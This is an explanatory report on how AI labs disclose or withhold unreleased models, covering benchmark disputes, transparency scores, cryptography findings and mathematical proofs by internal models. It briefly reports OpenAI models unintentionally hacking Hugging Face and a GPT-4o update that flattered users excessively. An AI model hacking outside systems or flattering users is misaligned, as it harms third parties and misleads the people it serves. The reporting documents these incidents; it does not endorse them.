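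Outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to finish, so experts have to check the reasoning behind it.

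Public repositories of code and proofs make some of that checking automatic. Labs released much of the new mathematics of 2026 as proofs in Lean. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one the lab describes, which often takes an expert, according to the post on Green's blog. Repositories also seldom include the prompts, the computing bill or the failed attempts, so readers can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing whether the model solves one such problem in two or one in a thousand.

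Labs report failures most systematically in system cards, but the lab writes the card, picks most of the tests and decides when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was unusual because models that stay inside a lab usually get no public card.

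Benchmark scores that a lab announces before release are harder to rely on, because outsiders usually cannot repeat the test. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI had compiled with OpenAI's funding. When the model went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more test-time compute, the model on sale was a different version, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems, so OpenAI had not necessarily misreported its score.

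Outside testing before release does not entirely solve this problem. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested the early o3 and measured 76% at the cheaper of two settings. It later measured 53% for the public version at a medium setting. Both results were sound, but customers never got the version that scored 76%.

Incident reports describe what models do in situations nobody staged. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI acknowledged in a report the next month that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A victim like Hugging Face can compare the lab's account with its own records. When an incident happens entirely inside the lab, outsiders may never hear of it, and if they do, they have to rely on the lab's account.

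Staff remarks are often the earliest source of information and usually the least detailed. An employee can let slip that a model exists or roughly when it will appear, but outsiders can rarely verify this, and many employees own shares in the company. Some have also had reasons to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

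News can also leak through people a lab has briefed. In late November 2026 many cryptographers knew about a forthcoming Anthropic paper, and one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text, so Hoskinson could keep the title secret and later prove he had known it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Michael DeBono then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The public learned the paper's subject before Anthropic's announcement but could not yet check the result.

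### How disclosure has changed since 2019

OpenAI set the first well-known precedent for withholding a language model in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue text so fluently that the company worried it would be used for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

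Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy of the model with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers some months to work on detecting machine-written text, but prolonging it much further would have been pointless.

In March 2023, OpenAI did nearly the reverse with GPT-4, putting the model on sale at once but withholding its description. The technical report contains many pages of test results but nothing about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding these details. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly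 in the past.

Google DeepMind kept publishing freely for longer. In April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Researchers also said it was reluctant to release results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

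The most systematic measure of the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company out of 100, with one point for each specified piece of information it publishes about its main model and how people use it. Companies can submit their own reports, and if a company declines, the researchers search public documents instead. The third edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and covers 13 companies.

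| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. The fall in the average somewhat overstates the decline, because the researchers added new, often harder questions and scored a different set of companies. Meta's drop is too large for the questions alone to explain, especially as IBM improved by 31 points in the same period. The index is also of limited use for assessing unreleased models, since a lab could earn full marks for its public model without ever mentioning a stronger one.

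The index also misses studies that a lab decides not to publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims from four people that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company that September, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

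After that departure, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on how people use AI and on where disruption might arise.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute, because the best evidence would be papers that OpenAI never released. Its publication of GDPval, in which a rival's model came first, counts against the idea that it hides everything unflattering. But losing to a competitor on one test is much less awkward than evidence that the whole industry's products destroy jobs. Kwon's position would also permit the behaviour that Cunningham objected to. If the company holds back a study of a problem until it can offer a solution, the public may not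 see the study for a long time.

### Competition and cost

Competition is the oldest reason for secrecy, and Nelson's theory explains it well. By Amodei's estimate, American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so one good method could account for most of a company's lead.

Secrets of this kind do not last long, though. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, but four months after the release DeepSeek published a detailed method for training a model of similar ability. Those months may have been very valuable to OpenAI, but until then independent researchers had no full account of an important new technique.

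Labs also sometimes apply the competitive argument too broadly. It is a good reason to withhold a training recipe, but publishing safety results or a study of employment would do little to help a rival build a better model.

Labs keep some models internal because they cost too much to run. OpenAI released the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, many times the price of its ordinary models. Within two months, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its API because a newer one did similar work for much less. Serving customers also takes up chips that researchers could otherwise use. A lab with a better but more expensive model may reasonably prefer to keep it for research and sell a smaller one.

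A shortage of chips explains why a lab would withhold a model better than cost does, especially if the model thinks for hours about each question. A lab can charge more for a model that is expensive to run, and an organisation with an urgent problem might pay far more than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview if a model could solve it. Outsiders cannot check either explanation, because labs do not publish what a query costs them or how many chips they have to spare.

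### Misuse

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a lab withholding a model to prevent misuse. The model's ability to find software flaws is as useful to the people who repair them as to attackers. Anthropic gave it first to companies that maintain important software so they could start repairs before attackers had a comparable tool. The danger was also easier to confirm than with GPT-2. A browser's maker can test whether a flaw reported by a model is real, but nobody could test in 2019 whether releasing GPT-2 would lead to a flood of online propaganda.

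Restricting access disadvantages everyone outside the chosen group. Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, calls it "restricted distribution" and objects that it keeps the most capable models from people who have to evaluate them. An insurer that covers companies against cyberattacks needs to know how much more likely an attack has become, but may have to rely on reports from the model's developer and a few testers. Small software companies and hospitals may also depend on programs that no partner maintains. Anthropic decided who got early access, and it had a commercial interest in many of the same customers.

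The head start was also short. Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and other labs soon had models with similar abilities. At the start of September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies had arrived at much the same compromise, which was to give the public most of a model's capabilities and restrict the dangerous ones to vetted users.

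This compromise depends on filters that can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. In November, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases because its filters were too weak. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, the programs that look for harmful requests, were not yet at the standard that more capable models require. He gave no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the classifiers fell or when the pause should end.

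### Unreliable behaviour and the pace of development

A model may also be unsafe to release because its developers cannot rely on it to behave as they intend, even when the user means no harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that employees at both companies were debating this concern. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some wanted the labs to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

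An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not estimate what share of employees agree with them. Still, she has two dozen, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither spokesperson denied in the replies she quotes that the debate was taking place.

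The case for withholding a model is that a release is hard to undo. Within days, millions of people may connect a new model to their email, files and bank accounts, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would then occur many times a day. Inside a lab, fewer people use the model and the staff can watch it more closely.

Anthropic's spokesperson identified the main weakness in that argument. An unreleased model can still do damage inside the lab, where it may have access to the company's code and to the training of its successors. The lab also loses the chance to learn from public use, so it may miss faults that its employees don't notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so excessively that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Automated tests and small trials with users had looked good, and a few expert testers had felt that something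 was slightly off, but only public use showed how serious the problem was.

Amodei's essay of 30 November partly met the objection, because several of its measures apply inside Anthropic. The company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and to protect the weights from theft. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the law require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

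The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put these measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results as medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Who would apply it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic, already under way | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
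| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | All frontier labs, if it became law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep running experiments and improving existing AI models, so the next training run may start later but with better methods. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model, and each one would otherwise speed up work on the next.

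These estimates probably overstate how much delay the waiting periods would cause. They assume that a lab keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longer version of the wait would have to cover every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic has promised only a trial for models that advance the frontier. But Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. His group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, including an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to reach an agreement with China, so he has reason to emphasise how little a few weeks achieve. Amodei justified the step mainly by better security and alignment, so days of delay are an incomplete measure of its value.

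Sceptics asked whether Anthropic was giving up anything by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company might have just finished some pretraining runs and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out, but there is some evidence that the company was doing more than it needed to for good publicity. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

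Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as expensive. However, rumours about the company's work on encryption had spread over the weekend, and the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### National security

The rumours had some basis. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies said that the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

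The companies withheld nearly everything a cryptographer would want to know. The statement does not identify the affected systems or the models, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

The argument for secrecy is unusually strong for flaws in the mathematics of encryption. When researchers find a flaw in one company's software, they commonly tell the company, give it about 90 days to issue a repair and then publish. But no single company or person can repair a flaw in the mathematics. Banks, governments and websites would all have to switch methods, which can take years, and anyone who learned the attack in the meantime could use it. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

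The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, had urged an immediate move to these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the new American standards do not share the weaknesses they had found. Both brought forward the conversion of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because this would be expensive, it is the best evidence in the statement that they take the findings seriously.

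Anthropic had treated another cryptographic discovery differently. On 30 November it published the paper whose title had leaked, which concerns the lattice problems behind some of the main post-quantum methods. Aaronson explained that, if the result is correct, a quantum computer could in theory solve these problems much faster than cryptographers had assumed. The attack would still need quantum computing on an astronomical scale, and no such machine exists. Anthropic could therefore publish the result with little risk, and cryptographers could use it to choose safer designs. Anthropic probably withheld the other weaknesses because they affect cryptography that people rely on today.

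Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known argument against going further than careful disclosure. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports such disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, but objects to slowing down the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a business interest, but her argument does not depend on it.

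The joint statement gives some support to Goldwasser's view. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, a third could probably do the same, and might not report them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her point about adversaries in the statement, but she also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent review in her article. That is harder to reconcile with withholding the methods indefinitely, and the companies gave no date for publishing them.

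The government's request to the labs is less clear. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request for a pause, which he attributed to the Trump administration, but could not establish whether all the labs had complied. He wrote that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA then disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

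VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, a lab that delays a release may be following an instruction it cannot discuss, and its public explanation may be incomplete.

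## Mathematical results from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Between July 2025 and December 2026, such models moved from problems in a contest for school pupils to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### From contest problems to research

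OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed skill at very hard exercises but gave little evidence of research ability, because the problems already have known solutions and contestants have only a few hours.

First Proof, a challenge that ran in February 2026, came much closer to research. Specialists contributed ten problems from their own fields that they had already solved, and at least a couple had been open for years before they solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company tried all ten on a model still in training. At first the model solved problems 9 and 10. As training went on it also solved problem 6, and problem 4 two days later. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and, after hearing from experts, judged that at least five were probably correct. It had also believed its answer to problem 2 was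 correct, but changed its mind after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

The staff helped more than they would have in a controlled test. They sometimes suggested that the model return to a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof that experts found hard to follow. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as it would have liked. It did not say how much the work cost.

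### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are drawn on a flat sheet. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the problem with nine points, which give 8 such pairs in a straight row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. In a large grid, each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points, so the total is about 2n.

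Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Suppose neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. Two points are then one unit apart if they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps along one and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid now has 12 points one unit away instead of 4, and the total number of pairs rises to about 6n.

The 12 comes from how 5 factors in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Each Gaussian integer corresponds to the grid point a steps across and b steps up. Although 5 is an ordinary prime, here it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). The points at distance 5 from the centre come from multiplying two factors, each either 2 + i or 2 − i. The possible products are 3 + 4i, 3 − 4i and 5. Rotating each by quarter turns gives four points, so there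 are 12 in all.

Numbers with more prime factors of this kind offer more choices, so each point has more partners. But they are also larger, so the grid needs many more points before the gain appears. Erdős found the best balance between these two effects and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. His conjectured limit is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

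| Arrangement of n points | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Straight row | n − 1 |
| Square grid | about 2n |
| Erdős's rescaled grid, with C a constant | n^(1 + C/log log n) |
| New construction, for infinitely many values of n | at least n^1.014 |
| Limit for any arrangement, proved in 1984 | a constant times n^(4/3) |

The model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The model's proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, refined the argument and showed that δ can be 0.014.

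The improvement is trivial for any number of points you could draw. With a trillion points, n^0.014 is only about 1.5, so the formula guarantees fewer pairs than a square grid provides. But the extra exponent in Erdős's construction keeps shrinking as n grows, while 0.014 stays fixed, so the new construction eventually gives more pairs, by an ever larger factor.

The main idea was to replace the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems. The Gaussian integers form a flat grid, where a point can gain partners only if the numbers get bigger. The new systems form grids in many dimensions and have more symmetries, which create many more differences of length one. The model's proof then projects the high-dimensional grid onto the plane, like a shadow. As the dimension rises, the grid needs more points, but the number of partners per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of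 n. To show that suitable number systems exist, the model used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Number theorists knew both well but had not expected them to matter for a problem about points in the plane.

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and had given it a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. Scientific American reports that the staff simply asked whether Erdős was right, and the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians, including Sawin, Timothy Gowers and Daniel Litt, to check the proof. They confirmed it and wrote a companion paper, although they saw only an edited version of the reasoning. OpenAI did not say what the work cost, but it reran the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published how often its models succeeded,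 which is more than most such announcements offer.

Gowers called the result a milestone. Others thought the model had been somewhat lucky in its problem. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and had been trying to prove it, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the mathematicians who checked the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. The model used existing tools, so the proof is better evidence of its persistence and breadth of knowledge than of an ability to invent theory. Still, mathematicians found the idea useful. Within months, Sawin, Thomas Bloom and two colleagues had written a paper showing that the well-known sum-product conjecture is also false for real numbers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists the paper among the research that followed from the disproof.

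### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten mathematical advances from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's document is 249 pages long, and the company said the main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade.

One result concerns colouring the links between every pair of people at a party. To guarantee a triangle of a single colour, you need six people if you use two colours and 17 if you use three. The model proved that the number of people needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours, which settled another of Erdős's problems. Other results covered how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, how many distinct messages an error-correcting code can hold, and how hard it is to approximate a lattice problem related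 to post-quantum cryptography. The model also proved that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are the mathematics of symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that finite rearrangements cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy.

The model found the arguments, and OpenAI's staff used it to turn them into manuscripts. The model then formalized each proof in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the results being correct but said it would be misleading to claim human authorship of the proofs.

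OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a model it already sold. The wording suggests a total of $2,000, or about $200 per problem, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. Both figures are tiny compared with research budgets, but neither includes the problems the model failed to solve. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many of those there were, and he wanted to see the prompts.

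OpenAI released a version of this model, GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks after the ten results appeared. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on 8 September that the release had happened that week.

### What a Lean check guarantees

A referee who reads a long proof may miss a gap, especially if the author writes that a step is obvious. Lean requires a justification for every step. The author has to write the theorem and every definition in precise code, and a small central program, the kernel, checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Everything ultimately rests on a few axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If the author leaves a gap, Lean marks the theorem as incomplete. When the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. To guard against bugs, reviewers can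 run the same proof through several kernels written by different people.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this could write a formula that looks right and prove it, but end up with a different theorem from the one they intended. An author can also assume so much that no object satisfies the assumptions, which makes the theorem true but worthless.

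A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The check also cannot show whether a result is new or important, whether the proof credits earlier work, or how much a person helped the model.

AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. Anthropic has used AI to produce a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem had already been proved, so the achievement was checking the proof formally. Anthropic argues that using AI in this way could reduce the work of evaluating new results, which can take years.

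### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI began training its next internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They decided to try the new model on all the open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the model had solved one by 5 September.

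The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them for aircraft and weather forecasts. They treat a fluid as continuous rather than as separate molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe the fluid if this happened. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, smooths out its motion, and it seemed possible that this would always prevent a breakdown.

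OpenAI's system proved that viscosity does not always prevent it. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that gets thinner and longer and spins ever faster, while its total energy stays finite. Near the end, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous. The hard part was making them cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth.

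The official problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require a proof that a flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which allow an outside force. The proof does not show whether a moving fluid can break down without one.

The staff played a large part in steering the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents also worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In about 50 hours, the agents proved that those equations can break down too, without any outside force. This made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target, so the staff moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from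 each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI published both versions on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of the company's mathematicians. A dispute over credit followed, because two outside mathematicians had been working on a closely related problem.

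Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The token counts support this. The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens were used on Navier–Stokes, and they would cost $6.5 million at that price. OpenAI's own cost may have been quite different, because the public price includes a profit margin and the internal model may be more expensive to run.

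The Navier–Stokes proof cost thousands of times as much as a typical problem in the August batch, and it used a newer model and far more human direction. Because all three changed at once, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. OpenAI has not said whether a single agent, or Astra with the same budget, could have found the proof.

### The October release in numbers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all from the Navier–Stokes model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

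The staff had much less to do this time. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI named two exceptions to the standard procedure. One concerned a region where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, has no zeros. A person had edited that paper to make it easier to read. The other proved the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, the CM abelian varieties. The full conjecture is another Millennium problem.

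OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and Lean versions of many proofs, and warned that papers without a Lean version might contain errors.

The 372 figure counts families of results and the 4,000 figure counts open problems, so their ratio, 9.3%, is not the model's success rate. A family is a group of related results, with nearly two papers on average, and it may answer several of the problems or only part of one. If the 372 families together answered 600 problems, the success rate would be 15%. If each family dealt with one problem but a third of them made only partial progress, the rate of full solutions would be about 6%.

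The choice of problems matters just as much, because the same model could have solved a very different percentage of a different list. A list of 4,000 minor questions that few people had ever tried would be a much easier test than 4,000 questions that specialists had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI chose the list and decided which answers were worth publishing.

Some of the papers are also wrong. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that October after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version. Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that figure includes only the errors people had found, and checking hundreds of specialised papers takes a long time.

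The three-hour average has a similar problem because it leaves out failures. If each family counts as one result and the model spent as long on each failed problem as on each successful one, it would have tried nearly 11 problems for every family it produced. Each family would then have taken about 32 hours, including the failed attempts, which is still very little time. The true figure may be higher, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit.

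Even with these problems, outsiders can learn more about reliability from the October release than from the August one. In August OpenAI published ten successes without a count of attempts. The October figures at least show that the model failed to produce a publishable result on many problems.

### Matrix multiplication and four-dimensional spheres

OpenAI added releases to the collection on 26 October, 24 November and 4 December. The November release settled how fast a computer can multiply two very large matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries that needs only about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected that it could eventually reach 2, which is the lowest possible value because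 the answer itself has n² entries.

The exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI had published the first half of the proof, a method that reaches 9/4, in early October. Maier reports that Rafael Pass later gave an independent proof that constructs the method, and that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the argument for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Experts can therefore use this later work, as well as the model's paper and a computer check, to assess the first half.

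The second half, published on 24 November in a 111-page paper, proves that no method can do better. If someone had a faster method, they could use it repeatedly to compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But the model proved separately that such networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method cannot exist.

The Lean version covers slightly less than the paper. It proves that the exponent is 9/4 for methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, so this gap is small. The paper also proves a lower limit on the number of multiplications or divisions needed to multiply two tables of any given size. The Lean version leaves this out, so readers still have to rely on the written argument for it.

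At the end of November, Maier had found no report of anyone outside OpenAI running the Lean check. A few days later, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such proofs, described its own check in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). It had rebuilt 592 modules of OpenAI's code on its own machines and run them through two separate checking programs.

The December release disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two coordinates fix a position on it, and a four-dimensional sphere needs four. Mathematicians can compare two such spaces by asking whether a continuous map, one without tears or jumps, takes one space onto the other and back. They can also require the map to be smooth in both directions, with no sharp corners.

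GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference between continuous and smooth matching with the function y = x³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. One such map doesn't show that two spaces can't be matched smoothly, since another map between them might be smooth in both directions. An exotic sphere is a space that can be matched to the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly by any map. OpenAI's unnamed internal model proved that exotic spheres exist in four dimensions.

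Six papers describe several ways to build the spaces and conclude that there are infinitely many. The Lean theorem proves only that one exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The lead paper distinguishes the spaces with Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, while the Lean proof counts solutions to equations from physics. The Lean check therefore confirms the lead paper's main conclusion but not its argument.

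GeekRadar reports that the Lean proof had passed a public build, using only the standard axioms and with no missing steps. On 5 December specialists were just starting to examine the papers. The site Go Check Yourself had scanned the code that day but had not yet done its own build of the proof, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026).

### Anthropic's proofs

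Anthropic's main results concern the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics, and the invariant subspace problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the paper and wrote a shorter explanation for experts, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

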